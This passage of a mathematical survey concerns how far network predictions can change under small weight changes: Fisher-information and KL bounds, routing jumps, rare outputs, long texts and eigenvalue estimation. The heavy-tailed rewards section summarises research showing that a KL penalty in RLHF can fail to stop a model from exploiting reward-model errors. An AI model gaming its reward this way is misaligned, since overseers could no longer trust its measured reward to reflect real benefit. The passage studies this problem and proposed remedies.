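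Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave γ unchanged, so rescaling layers cannot inflate it as it inflates λ_max. This invariance also means that γ cannot replace λ_max in a bound. The divergences ½a²b² and 5,000a²b² have the same γ, although a given step produces 10,000 times as much divergence in the second. A low γ means that many nearby parameter changes have little effect on the predictions, but it does not limit the effect of the worst one.

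Lau and colleagues estimate γ for a trained network by sampling nearby weights, favouring those with low loss, and multiplying the average rise in loss by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. They tested this on deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no non-linear units) because theoretical values exist for those, and the estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true coefficients for image classifiers are unknown, so for those they only compare estimates between similar networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to singular points of three-layer networks, but it gives only upper bounds and covers only analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

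### Models that are not smooth

The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ does not vary smoothly with its parameter, because changing θ moves the edge of the interval. Raising θ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the density at every point in the old interval by a factor of 1.01, so the KL divergence is log 1.01, or 0.00995 nats. Raising θ by δ gives a divergence of log(1 + δ/θ), which is close to δ/θ when δ is small. Halving a small step therefore roughly halves the divergence, whereas in a smooth model it would roughly quarter it. Lowering θ by any amount makes the divergence infinite, because the old model produces some outputs that the new one cannot.

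The two definitions of Fisher information, as the variance of the score and as its mean square, give different values here. The score is −1/θ for every possible output, so its variance is zero and its mean square is 1/θ². With the variance, the local estimate of the KL divergence is zero. With the mean square, it is 0.00005 nats for the step from θ = 1 to θ = 1.01, which is 200 times too small. Even the path bound fails if F is the mean square, because it allows a TV of at most 0.005 and the true TV is 0.0099. The bound's factor of ½ depends on the score having mean zero, and here the mean is −1/θ.

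*On optimal designs for non-regular models* (Lin, Martin and Yang, 2018) replaces Fisher information with a quantity J that exists for non-regular models. It is defined by H² ≈ J|δ|^α, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance produced by a small parameter step δ. In a regular model with one parameter, α is 2 and J is F/4. For the uniform distribution, α is 1 and J is 1/θ. If a distribution slides along the line and its density rises from its lower edge like u^(β−1), with β between 1 and 2, then α = β. When β is above 2, the model is regular. The sliding density 30u²(1 − u)² from the section on quadratic growth has β = 3, which is why its Fisher information was finite even though its KL divergence was infinite.

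Softmax outputs prevent infinite divergences but do not guarantee smoothness, because the logits can jump. This can happen in a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many sub-networks called experts. A gate scores each expert for the current input, and the layer uses only the k experts with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as the input changes, the layer's output varies smoothly while the chosen set stays the same, but can jump where the scores of a chosen and an unchosen expert tie. Changes to the gate's weights can cause the same jumps, because near a tie two almost identical gates can activate different experts (*Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, 2026).

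Suppose a yes-or-no model has one expert with a logit of 2 and another with a logit of −2, and uses the first when a gate parameter θ is positive and the second otherwise. Moving θ from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the probability of yes from 88% to 12%, a KL divergence of 1.52 nats. The Fisher information is zero on both sides of the switch at θ = 0, so the quadratic estimate and the integral in the path bound are both zero.

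In a real layer, the gate's scores depend on the input, and a small change to the gate reroutes only the inputs near a tie. If a change of 0.01 reroutes one input in a thousand, and each rerouted input contributes 1.52 nats, the average divergence is about 0.0015 nats. A change of 0.02 reroutes about twice as many inputs, so the average divergence grows linearly, as it did for the uniform distribution. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a condition on the distribution of inputs that confines rerouting to narrow bands around the ties. Without such a condition, a small change could reroute a substantial share of the inputs.

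Whether a single input's routing changes depends on the margin, the gap between the lowest score the gate accepts and the highest it rejects. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that the same error leaves the routing unchanged when the margin is large but switches experts when the input is close to a boundary.

Tran Huu and colleagues also calculate how much of the input space lies near a tie. The share within a small distance ε of a tie between two experts is proportional to ε, and for ties among three experts it is proportional to ε², so nearly all close calls involve just two. They use this to justify a cheap remedy, which blends in the few experts whose scores fall just short of the threshold. The output then changes continuously, and in their experiments on language and vision tasks performance improved as well. (How much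 rerouting matters in large language models is a question for the later section on measurements.)

### Abrupt changes along the path

A local estimate can still fail when a jump is smoothed into a steep slope. Suppose the logit in the toy gate now climbs linearly from −2 to 2 as θ goes from −0.005 to 0.005. The Fisher information F is zero outside this band and reaches 40,000 at its centre. A step from −0.01 to 0.01 starts and ends where F is zero, so computing F at both ends does not reveal the change. The path bound is valid again because the model is continuous. It gives 0.87 for a true TV of 0.76, whatever the width of the band.

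Evaluating the model at several points along the path is the direct way to find such a band. Testing increasingly large steps from the start won't reveal the band until one of them reaches it. A mismatch does not necessarily come from the model. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch* notes that in low-precision arithmetic the gradient calculation can become unstable and amplify a rounding error.

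Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, search for abrupt changes with a method from physics. They choose one quantity T that influences a language model's output, which may be a number in the prompt, a sampling setting or the stage of training, and evaluate the model on an evenly spaced grid of values of T. For each point between two grid values, they average the output distributions over the L nearest values on each side and compute a distance between the two averages. A peak in this distance marks an abrupt change. The distance they mostly use reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from. It is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier is never wrong.

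The method is a finite version of the Fisher information. With L = 1 and a fine grid of spacing δT, the distance is proportional to F·δT² for KL divergence and similar measures with smooth formulas. TV is an exception because it shrinks in proportion to δT. With larger L, the method measures changes across a wider range of T that a local estimate would miss.

Arnold and colleagues' simplest test used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" for a range of whole numbers T. For each value, they sampled about 10,000 continuations of ten tokens. The distance had a clear peak around 42 for versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. The corresponding base models had no such peak, and neither did several models from Pythia, a family with public training checkpoints. When the prompt was just the number, all the Pythia models had a peak between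 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues suspect this peak comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because it encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two. A model's output can therefore change sharply without any change in what the model can do.

They also varied the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. For the smallest Pythia model and one prompt, they found peaks near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. The model nearly always produces the same text below the first peak, and its output becomes increasingly random above the second.

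A single pair of tokens can produce such a peak. If the two logits differ by g and the less likely token has probability p, the Fisher information F with respect to T is p(1 − p)g²/T⁴, which is greatest at T ≈ 0.24g. For g = 0.08, F peaks at about 700 near T = 0.02, compared with 1.2 at T = 0.005 and 0.0016 at T = 1. For a step from T = 0.005 to 0.05, the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is 0.0012 nats, but the true value is 0.18 nats, about 160 times larger. The path bound on TV for this step is 0.42, and the true TV is 0.17.

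Arnold and colleagues describe the change near 0.5 as more of a gradual crossover than a true phase transition. They saw a similar crossover in a basic model that draws each word independently, according to its overall frequency. The peak locations also depended strongly on the prompt.

Of the results from Arnold and colleagues, those for training bear most directly on weight changes. Using Pythia checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, they found a large peak at the start of training and another around step 80,000, at about the same time as a rapid change in the weights of one layer. With L = 1 and very short prompts, further peaks appeared near steps 20,000 and 40,000, and the one near 80,000 remained. These three were outliers, in which the output changed severely at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to its previous state. Arnold and colleagues leave open whether the outliers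 are connected to the weight changes. Two checkpoints on either side of an outlier would make similar predictions, so comparing only those two would miss it.

Hoogland and colleagues instead tracked the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They took the plateaus in the curve as boundaries between stages, and most of the stages matched changes in behaviour. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later formed the attention heads that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Other random seeds gave similar stages. In a second transformer, trained on a regression task, the coefficient showed clear boundaries that statistics of the Hessian did not. Both models are very small, and Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes in larger ones to be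 more gradual.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds a case of sudden change that is visible on a linear time axis, not just on the logarithmic axis where such changes often look sharpest. As a small transformer reorganised its output, a KL divergence and a measure of the spread of word counts both showed a sharp cusp. The divergence compares the distribution of word counts in the generated text with a Poisson distribution, which independent random words would produce. It can show when the change happened, but it does not measure how far the predictions moved from one checkpoint to the next.

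## What can change while the average KL divergence stays small?

Even if a bound correctly limits the average KL divergence over a set of inputs to 0.005 nats, predictions can change a great deal on a few of those inputs, on inputs outside the set, in the probabilities of rare outputs, and over long texts.

### Individual inputs

KL divergence is never negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the average is K, at most a fraction K/k of the inputs can have a divergence of k or more. With an average of 0.005 nats, at most 10% of inputs can reach 0.05 nats and at most 0.5% can reach 1 nat. The average alone gives no stronger limit. In a set of 10,000 equally weighted inputs, one input can have a divergence of 50 nats if all the others have zero.

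Applying Markov's inequality to the KL divergence before converting to total variation (TV) gives a tighter limit on how many inputs can change a lot. By Pinsker's inequality, a TV of 0.5 on an input requires a KL of at least 0.5 nats there, so if the average KL is 0.005 nats, at most 1% of inputs can have a TV that large. Converting first bounds the average TV by 0.05, and Markov's inequality then gives a limit of 10%.

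The most probable token can change at very little cost. If the top two tokens have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the cheapest way for the second to catch up is for each to take half of their combined probability. This costs

p₁ log(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ log(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂)).

If a model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 60% and 30%, changing which one ranks first takes a KL divergence of about 0.051 nats. If every input looked like that, an average of 0.005 nats would be enough to change the top token on about 10% of them. If the probabilities were 50.5% and 49.5%, the change would take only 0.00005 nats, so the same average could change the top token on every input. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) similarly argues that examples with small margins can switch class while the mean loss barely changes.

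### Inputs outside the set

Let F be the Fisher matrix of the set on which the KL divergence is known to be small, and F_new the Fisher matrix of some other input. Using the quadratic estimate for both, the largest possible change on the new input is the maximum of ½ δᵀF_newδ subject to ½ δᵀFδ ≤ k. At the maximum, the gradients of the two expressions are parallel:

F_new δ = ν F δ.

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem with eigenvalue ν. Multiplying both sides by ½δᵀ shows that the change on the new input is ν times the change on the set, so the largest change is ν_max · k. If F were the identity matrix, ν_max would be the largest eigenvalue of F_new.

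For example, suppose a linear model predicts a number with mean θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and Gaussian noise of variance 1. The Fisher matrix for one input x is xxᵀ, the KL divergence after a parameter change δ is exactly ½(δ·x)², and ν_max is xᵀF⁻¹x. If half the inputs in the set are (1, 0.1) and half are (1, −0.1), their average Fisher matrix F is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. For the new input (1, 1), ν_max is 1 + 100 = 101. An average KL divergence of 0.005 nats on the set therefore allows up to 0.505 nats on the new input, which corresponds to a TV of 0.38. The parameter change that reaches this maximum is almost entirely in θ₂, which has little effect on predictions for the set because the second entry of each input is only ±0.1.

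If every input in the set were (1, 0), θ₂ would have no effect on any of them, and the change at (1, 1) would have no limit. In general, the change is unbounded whenever some direction v has Fv = 0 but F_new v ≠ 0. (Directions that leave every prediction unchanged, such as the rescaling of layers, are harmless because F_new v is zero as well.)

If the set includes the new input with weight w, then δᵀFδ is at least w·δᵀF_newδ, so ν_max is at most 1/w. In the linear example, giving (1, 1) a weight of 1% cuts ν_max from 101 to 50.5.

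Limiting the length of δ also bounds the change on a new input. If ‖δ‖ ≤ r and the estimate on the set is at most k, then δᵀ(F + cI)δ ≤ 4k with c = 2k/r². The change on the new input is therefore at most 2k times the largest generalized eigenvalue of F_new against F + cI. With every input in the set at (1, 0), k = 0.005 and r = 1, the bound for (1, 1) is 1.01 nats, and the true maximum is 0.60. People usually add a term like cI for numerical reasons, but it also limits the length of δ, and in directions where F is zero, c alone determines the bound.

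Yang (2022), in *A general framework for probabilistic sensitivity analysis with respect to distribution parameters*, calculated which changes in uncertain design parameters would most alter the chance of fatigue failure in a marine riser, a pipe between the seabed and a platform, for a fixed KL change in the pipe's response. Two coefficients of the material's fatigue curve completely dominated the result. They affect whether the pipe fails but not how it moves, so the KL constraint did not restrict them.

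*CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the same calculation to stop a language model from revealing certain data, with only query access to the model. It trains one small model to diverge from a frozen copy of itself on the data to forget while staying close to it on the data to retain. Queries on which the two disagree go to the frozen copy instead of the main model. Queries about the data to forget and the data to retain can be nearly identical, for example the same question about two different authors, so avoiding every direction that matters for retained data would also remove directions needed to tell them apart. *CBD* instead picks the directions with the largest generalized eigenvalues, estimated with the empirical Fisher plus a multiple of the identity. On one benchmark the system kept a model utility score of 74.90, about 15% above the next-best method, though this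 result tests the whole system and not the eigenvalue calculation alone.

### Predictions that the training data leave undetermined

If the set is the training data, a large ν_max means that the model's prediction on that input could have been different with little effect on the fit. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, look for such inputs using the Hessian of the training loss. They take the gradient of the prediction, remove its components along the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and use the length of what remains as a score. This score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under small random weight changes in the flat directions.

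Madras and colleagues compared the score with the disagreement among twenty networks that differed only in their random seed. Across test inputs, the correlation between the score and the spread of the twenty predictions was between 0.50 and 0.87 on four small datasets. A harder test used photographs of celebrities. The network was trained only on faces where the label, such as "male", agreed with an irrelevant attribute, such as "wearing eyeglasses". The score was then used to detect faces where the two disagreed, at least 90% of which the network misclassified. When the label was "male", a version of the score based on the loss gradient had an AUC of 0.77 for eyeglasses and 0.68 for hats, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the label was "attractive", the AUC was about 0.45 for both attributes, worse than chance.

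Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, average over weight changes instead of choosing the worst one. They draw δ from a Gaussian whose covariance is large in directions that barely affect the training predictions, and score an input by its expected KL divergence. This score is proportional to the sum of the generalized eigenvalues of F_new against F plus a multiple of the identity. On six problems, such as recognising white wines with a model trained on red ones, it often matched or beat an ensemble of five networks. On one image dataset it did worse than the entropy of the model's output until Sharma and colleagues restricted it to the later layers.

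These experiments support using F to rank inputs by how much their predictions can change. They do not test whether ν_max · k is an accurate limit in nats, which also depends on the quadratic estimate holding on both the set and the new input.

### Rare outputs

Suppose an event has probability p under the old model and q under the new one. The KL divergence over all outputs is at least the divergence between the two-outcome distributions (event or no event), as in the proof of Pinsker's inequality. The two are equal when the new model scales every probability inside the event by q/p and every probability outside it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Setting the two-outcome divergence equal to the KL budget therefore gives the exact largest q the budget allows. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to prove general bounds on TV.

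For KL(old‖new), the two-outcome divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If an event's probability rises from p = 10⁻⁶ to q, the first term of the KL divergence, p log(p/q), is negligible and the rest is close to −log(1 − q). A KL divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows q to reach 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%, which is ten thousand times p. This limit barely depends on p when p is so small.

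KL(new‖old) is about q(log(q/p) − 1) when the event's old probability p and new probability q are both small. If p is one in a million, q can rise to about 0.16% at a divergence of 0.01 nats, since 0.00157 × 6.36 = 0.01.

| Old probability | Highest new probability, KL(old‖new) = 0.01 | Highest new probability, KL(new‖old) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.05% | 0.38% |
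| 1 in a million | 1.00% | 0.16% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.995% | 0.08% |

A rare event's probability can rise from p under the old model to a much larger but still small q under the new one while the KL divergence stays small in both directions. KL(old‖new) averages over the old model's outputs, which almost never include the event, so the only positive contribution comes from the slightly lower probability the new model gives to everything else. KL(new‖old) counts the event as often as the new model produces it, but each occurrence adds only log(q/p).

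### Heavy-tailed rewards

That logarithm causes a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a learned reward model. Developers usually add a penalty on KL(new‖old), hoping that a model close to the original will not exploit errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail. If the rewards of the old model's outputs have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t, then a new model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

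The construction raises the probability of a reward above t to about 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to the average reward. If the old probability of exceeding t is t⁻³, the KL divergence is 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the old probability is e^(−t), the KL divergence is about 1 nat at both values, because the log of the old probability falls in proportion to t. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails like this one, a small KL divergence implies a small gain in average reward.

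If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, the extra reward can bring almost no extra benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. The two reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, they found only modest rewards on extremely improbable text. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The problem does not arise with a bounded reward, because its average can change by at most its range times the total variation distance.

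Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The order-2 version is

D₂ = log Σ_y new(y)²/old(y).

If D₂ is at most 0.01, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise only to about one in 10,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most √(e^(D₂) − 1) standard deviations of the old rewards, or about 0.1 standard deviations here. This bound holds whenever the old rewards have finite variance, so it covers the t⁻³ example.

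Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for every order above 1, for rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) up to scale, for some θ > 0. The bound does not cover power laws such as t⁻³. It rules out unlimited gains, but it does not show that a small budget means a small gain, because it contains constants that do not vanish as the budget goes to zero. In their experiments, they made rewards heavy-tailed artificially or attacked the reward model, and higher-order penalties limited the inflation better than KL did.

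For small δ, a Rényi divergence of order α is approximately (α/2) δᵀFδ, which is α times the approximation for KL. Apart from this constant factor, these penalties differ only in the higher-order terms, which the Fisher matrix doesn't capture.

### Long outputs

The probability that a language model gives to a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the text is a sum over tokens. Taking expectations gives the chain rule:

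KL over texts = Σ_t E[ KL for token t, given the preceding tokens ].

The preceding tokens must be sampled from the old model for KL(old‖new) and from the new model for KL(new‖old), the form Entesari and colleagues use. An average over human-written text can differ from both.

At an average of 0.001 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 1 nat, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a TV of up to 0.71. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits TV, but the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), still does. Its proof uses the overlap B = Σ_y √(P(y)Q(y)). Since B is the average of √(Q/P) over outputs from P, Jensen's inequality gives log B ≥ −½KL. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) spells out this step. Writing |P − Q| as |√P − √Q|(√P + √Q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives TV ≤ √(1 − B²).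 Combining the two bounds gives the result.

| Tokens at 0.001 nats each | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit on TV | TV for independent yes-or-no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.89 |

The last column shows approximate true values for a model that writes "yes" or "no" at random with equal odds, and then changes those odds slightly. The change is almost undetectable from a single token, where the TV is 0.022, but it can be detected by counting the yeses in a long text. Adding up the TVs of the tokens gives a much looser bound, since the sum passes 1, the largest possible TV, after 45 tokens.

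The Fisher matrix adds up in the same way. For texts of n tokens it is n times the average matrix per token, so keeping the same limit on TV requires a radius √n times smaller. In the earlier worked example, λ_max = 100 and r = 0.01 gave a TV of about 0.05 for a single prediction. For a text of 1,000 tokens, r would have to shrink to about 0.0003. Entesari and colleagues, who change a model's hidden states at each position, prove that the original model's Fisher matrix gives the right gradient of the whole-text divergence to first order. But their limit on the error grows with the total size of the changes at the other positions.

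By the chain rule, the average KL divergence can also stay small when a rare first token leads to a completely different text. Suppose the new model raises the probability of some first token from one in a million to 1%, and then writes something entirely unlike what the old model would have written. The change in the first token's probability contributes 0.01 nats to KL(old‖new). Even if the rest of the text diverges by 1,000 nats in either direction, it adds only 0.001, because the old model almost never starts that way. The total is 0.011 nats, or about 0.00001 per token over 1,000 tokens, for a change that affects one response in a hundred. KL(new‖old) is about 10 nats for the same change, because the new model starts that way 1% of the time.

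## How is the largest eigenvalue computed for a large network?

Computing the bounds requires λ_max, but F is too big to write down for a large network because it has one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 150 million parameters, which is small by current standards, F has 2.25 × 10¹⁶ entries and would take up 90 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Practical methods only multiply F by vectors, which doesn't require forming the matrix. Each vector has one entry per parameter and takes up 0.6 gigabytes for this model.

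### Multiplying F by a vector

For a softmax model, F = E_x[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J]. Working through this formula from right to left gives the product Fv in three steps for each input:

1. Compute u = Jv, the rate at which each logit changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation does this in one pass through the network.
2. Subtract the probability-weighted average of u from every entry of u, then multiply each entry by its probability. This applies diag(p) − ppᵀ without building it.
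3. Run an ordinary backward pass on the result, which multiplies it by Jᵀ.

Averaging over inputs gives Fv, using a few times as much computation as a gradient. In model B at (2, 1), moving along v = (1, 0) changes the mean at rate 1, and the backward pass turns this rate into (1, 2), the first column of F.

Fv can also be computed from gradients alone. To multiply the Hessian of the training loss by v, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compute the gradient at θ + εv and at θ − εv, subtract the second from the first, and divide by 2ε. The same steps give Fv if the loss is replaced by the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model, because F is the Hessian of that divergence at the copy's parameters. The method suits models whose parameters are spread across many GPUs, since each GPU shifts only its own share. One product for a model with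 32 billion parameters took 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

If the step ε is too large, higher derivatives affect the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors in the gradients are magnified. Granziol and Juarev predict from theory that the best value for 32-bit arithmetic is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². In their tests on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, however, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

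### Power iteration

The simplest algorithm starts from a random unit vector v, computes Fv, rescales it to unit length, and repeats with this as the new v. Each multiplication by F scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component along the top eigenvector gradually dominates. The estimate of λ_max is vᵀFv.

Since λ_max is the maximum of vᵀFv over all unit vectors, the estimate approaches it from below. If the algorithm stops too early, the estimate is too small, and a bound on total variation (TV) computed from it is not safe. Watching the estimate settle down does not remove this danger. Suppose F has one eigenvalue of 100, ten thousand eigenvalues of 50, and zeros otherwise, and the starting vector has components of equal size along all the eigenvectors:

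| Multiplications, k | Estimate vᵀFv | Upper limit (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.1 | 5,002 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 1,078 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 502 |
| 7 | 81.0 | 200 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 159 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 126 |

A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 1% would stop near 50, half the true value, and the TV bound would be 29% too low.

The last column shows how to get a safe limit from the same products. Draw the entries of the starting vector z from a standard normal distribution and leave its length alone. Its component along the top eigenvector is then also standard normal, and has a probability below 1% of being smaller than 0.01 in size. Otherwise the length of Fᵏz is at least 0.01 λ_maxᵏ, and therefore

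λ_max ≤ (100 ‖Fᵏz‖)^(1/k).

Once the top component dominates, the error of vᵀFv shrinks by a factor of (λ₂/λ_max)² per multiplication, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, applies power iteration to a much smaller matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ for a single input, and stops after 30 steps. Sun notes that convergence can be slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close, as they are for nearly uniform predictions. Sun also proves that the largest eigenvalue of this small matrix lies between the greatest value of p_c(1 − p_c) and twice that value, which bounds it without iteration.

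### The Lanczos algorithm

Power iteration discards every vector except the latest. The Lanczos algorithm uses all of them:

1. Choose a random unit vector q₁.
2. Compute z = Fq_j and record α_j = q_jᵀz.
3. Subtract from z its components along q₁, …, q_j. Record the length β_j of the remainder, and divide by it to get q_{j+1}.
4. After m rounds, build an m × m matrix with the α's on its diagonal and the β's next to them. Its largest eigenvalue is the estimate of λ_max.

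The Lanczos estimate is the largest value of vᵀFv among unit vectors v that are linear combinations of q₁, …, q_m. Power iteration's vector is one of these combinations, so Lanczos does at least as well with the same number of products. Both estimates approach λ_max from below. In the example above, Lanczos would find 100 after three products, because the matrix has only three distinct eigenvalues. Real spectra are less simple, but *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) notes that the estimates converge first at the edges of the spectrum, so a moderate number of steps is enough for the extreme eigenvalues even with 100 million parameters.

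In exact arithmetic, step 3 would need only the last two vectors. In floating-point arithmetic, the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and the small matrix acquires spurious copies of eigenvalues, which Granziol and Juarev call ghosts. The copies do not raise the maximum, but they make any count of large eigenvalues unreliable. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, by Meterez, Nair and colleagues, reports that using only the last two vectors lost accuracy after about 100 steps at any precision. They therefore stored all 1,200 vectors and subtracted the components more than once. For their model of 150 million parameters, the vectors took up 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. By their rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ_max/m², here about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

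Lanczos runs on larger models have used far fewer steps. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates the Hessian spectrum of a model with 70 billion parameters, and Granziol and Juarev extended this to one with 120 billion. They took ten Lanczos steps on 64-token texts and did not restore perpendicularity between the Lanczos vectors. The spectrum included very large negative eigenvalues, which F cannot have, so the result is not an estimate of λ_max for F.

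### The trace as an upper bound

The trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues. No eigenvalue is negative, so the trace is an upper bound on λ_max, though it can be a loose one. In the example with ten thousand eigenvalues of 50, the trace is 500,100, and the TV bound computed from it is 71 times as large as the one computed from λ_max. The square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues is also an upper bound on λ_max. It equals 5,001 in this example, which makes the TV bound seven times as large as the one computed from λ_max.

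Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of F and the sum of its squared eigenvalues without forming F. It uses a vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. When zᵀFz is averaged over z, the terms with z_i z_j for different i and j cancel and each z_i² is 1, so the average is the trace. Similarly, the average of ‖Fz‖² is the sum of squared eigenvalues. The standard deviation of zᵀFz is at most √2 times the square root of that sum. This bound is 1.4% of the trace in the example, but it can reach 141% if a single eigenvalue dominates. Averaging over n random vectors divides the standard deviation by √n. The estimate can fall below the true trace, so a safe bound needs a margin of a few standard deviations.

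Sun found a cheaper version that puts the random signs on the outputs instead of the parameters. For each input x and output y, draw a sign ξ_xy and form

h = Σ_x Σ_y √p(y | x) · ξ_xy · log p(y | x, θ),

treating the square root as a constant when differentiating. The gradient g of h takes one backward pass. On average, ggᵀ equals F summed over the inputs, because the signs cancel every cross term. The squared length of g therefore estimates the trace, and each squared entry estimates one diagonal entry with a standard deviation of at most √2 times its value. If 128 batches contribute about equally, the standard deviation falls to about 12.5%. On six combinations of model and task, with 128 batches of 64 inputs, Sun measured average errors of 11% to 22%.

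### Sampling error

Another option is to estimate F by averaging over outputs sampled from the model. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) compares two such estimators for the diagonal entries, one that averages squared scores and one that averages negative second derivatives of the log probability. The variance of both falls as 1/N for N samples. Squared scores need only gradients and are never negative. Second derivatives take more computation, can give negative estimates, and are biased for ReLU networks, but their variance is zero where the logits are linear in the parameters. For model A at p = 0.9, a single second derivative gives the exact value of 0.09. A single squared score has a standard deviation of 0.24, so estimating F with a standard error of 1% would take about 71,000 samples.

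Unusual inputs can make the sampling error in F much larger. Sun gives the example of a model whose logit is θx, with θ near zero, so that F is about a quarter of the average of x². If x has heavy enough tails, the relative error for a given number of samples can be arbitrarily large, because a few extreme inputs dominate F and most samples don't include them.

Sampling also biases the estimate of λ_max upward. From a single sampled output, the estimate of F is ssᵀ, where s is the score. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is ‖s‖², which on average equals the whole trace of F. More samples shrink this bias, but the largest eigenvalue of a noisy average still tends to be too high. Too few iterations push the estimate down, so the two errors can offset each other. The language-model measurements suggest that the choice of inputs matters less. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference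 between spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens, and Granziol and Juarev found no meaningful change when they used 30 times as much data.

### Labels from the data

For squared error, Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the data, multiplies each input's contribution by the square of its residual, the gap between label and prediction. In model B at (2, 1), F has a λ_max of 5 whatever the label. With a label of 2, which the model predicts exactly, the empirical Fisher is zero, and with a label of 5, its largest eigenvalue is 45. Neither value measures how far the predictions can move, so using either one could ruin a bound on them.

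Kunstner and colleagues argue, against a common defence of the empirical Fisher, that a good fit makes it agree with F only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has enough data for its capacity. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement: in their logistic-regression examples, the empirical Fisher approximated F well only for the well-specified model, which classified 73% of points correctly, while the misspecified models classified at least 85% correctly. They also point out that sampling one output from the model takes no more computation than using the label and gives an unbiased estimate of F.

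Sun found that, for a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the diagonal of the empirical Fisher was off by a factor of 54 on average, compared with 16% for the random-sign estimate. On image classification with 100 classes, the empirical Fisher's error was only 17%. These figures average the relative errors of individual weights, so weights whose true diagonal entries are tiny can dominate the average. The figures also do not directly give the error in λ_max.

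### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored forms

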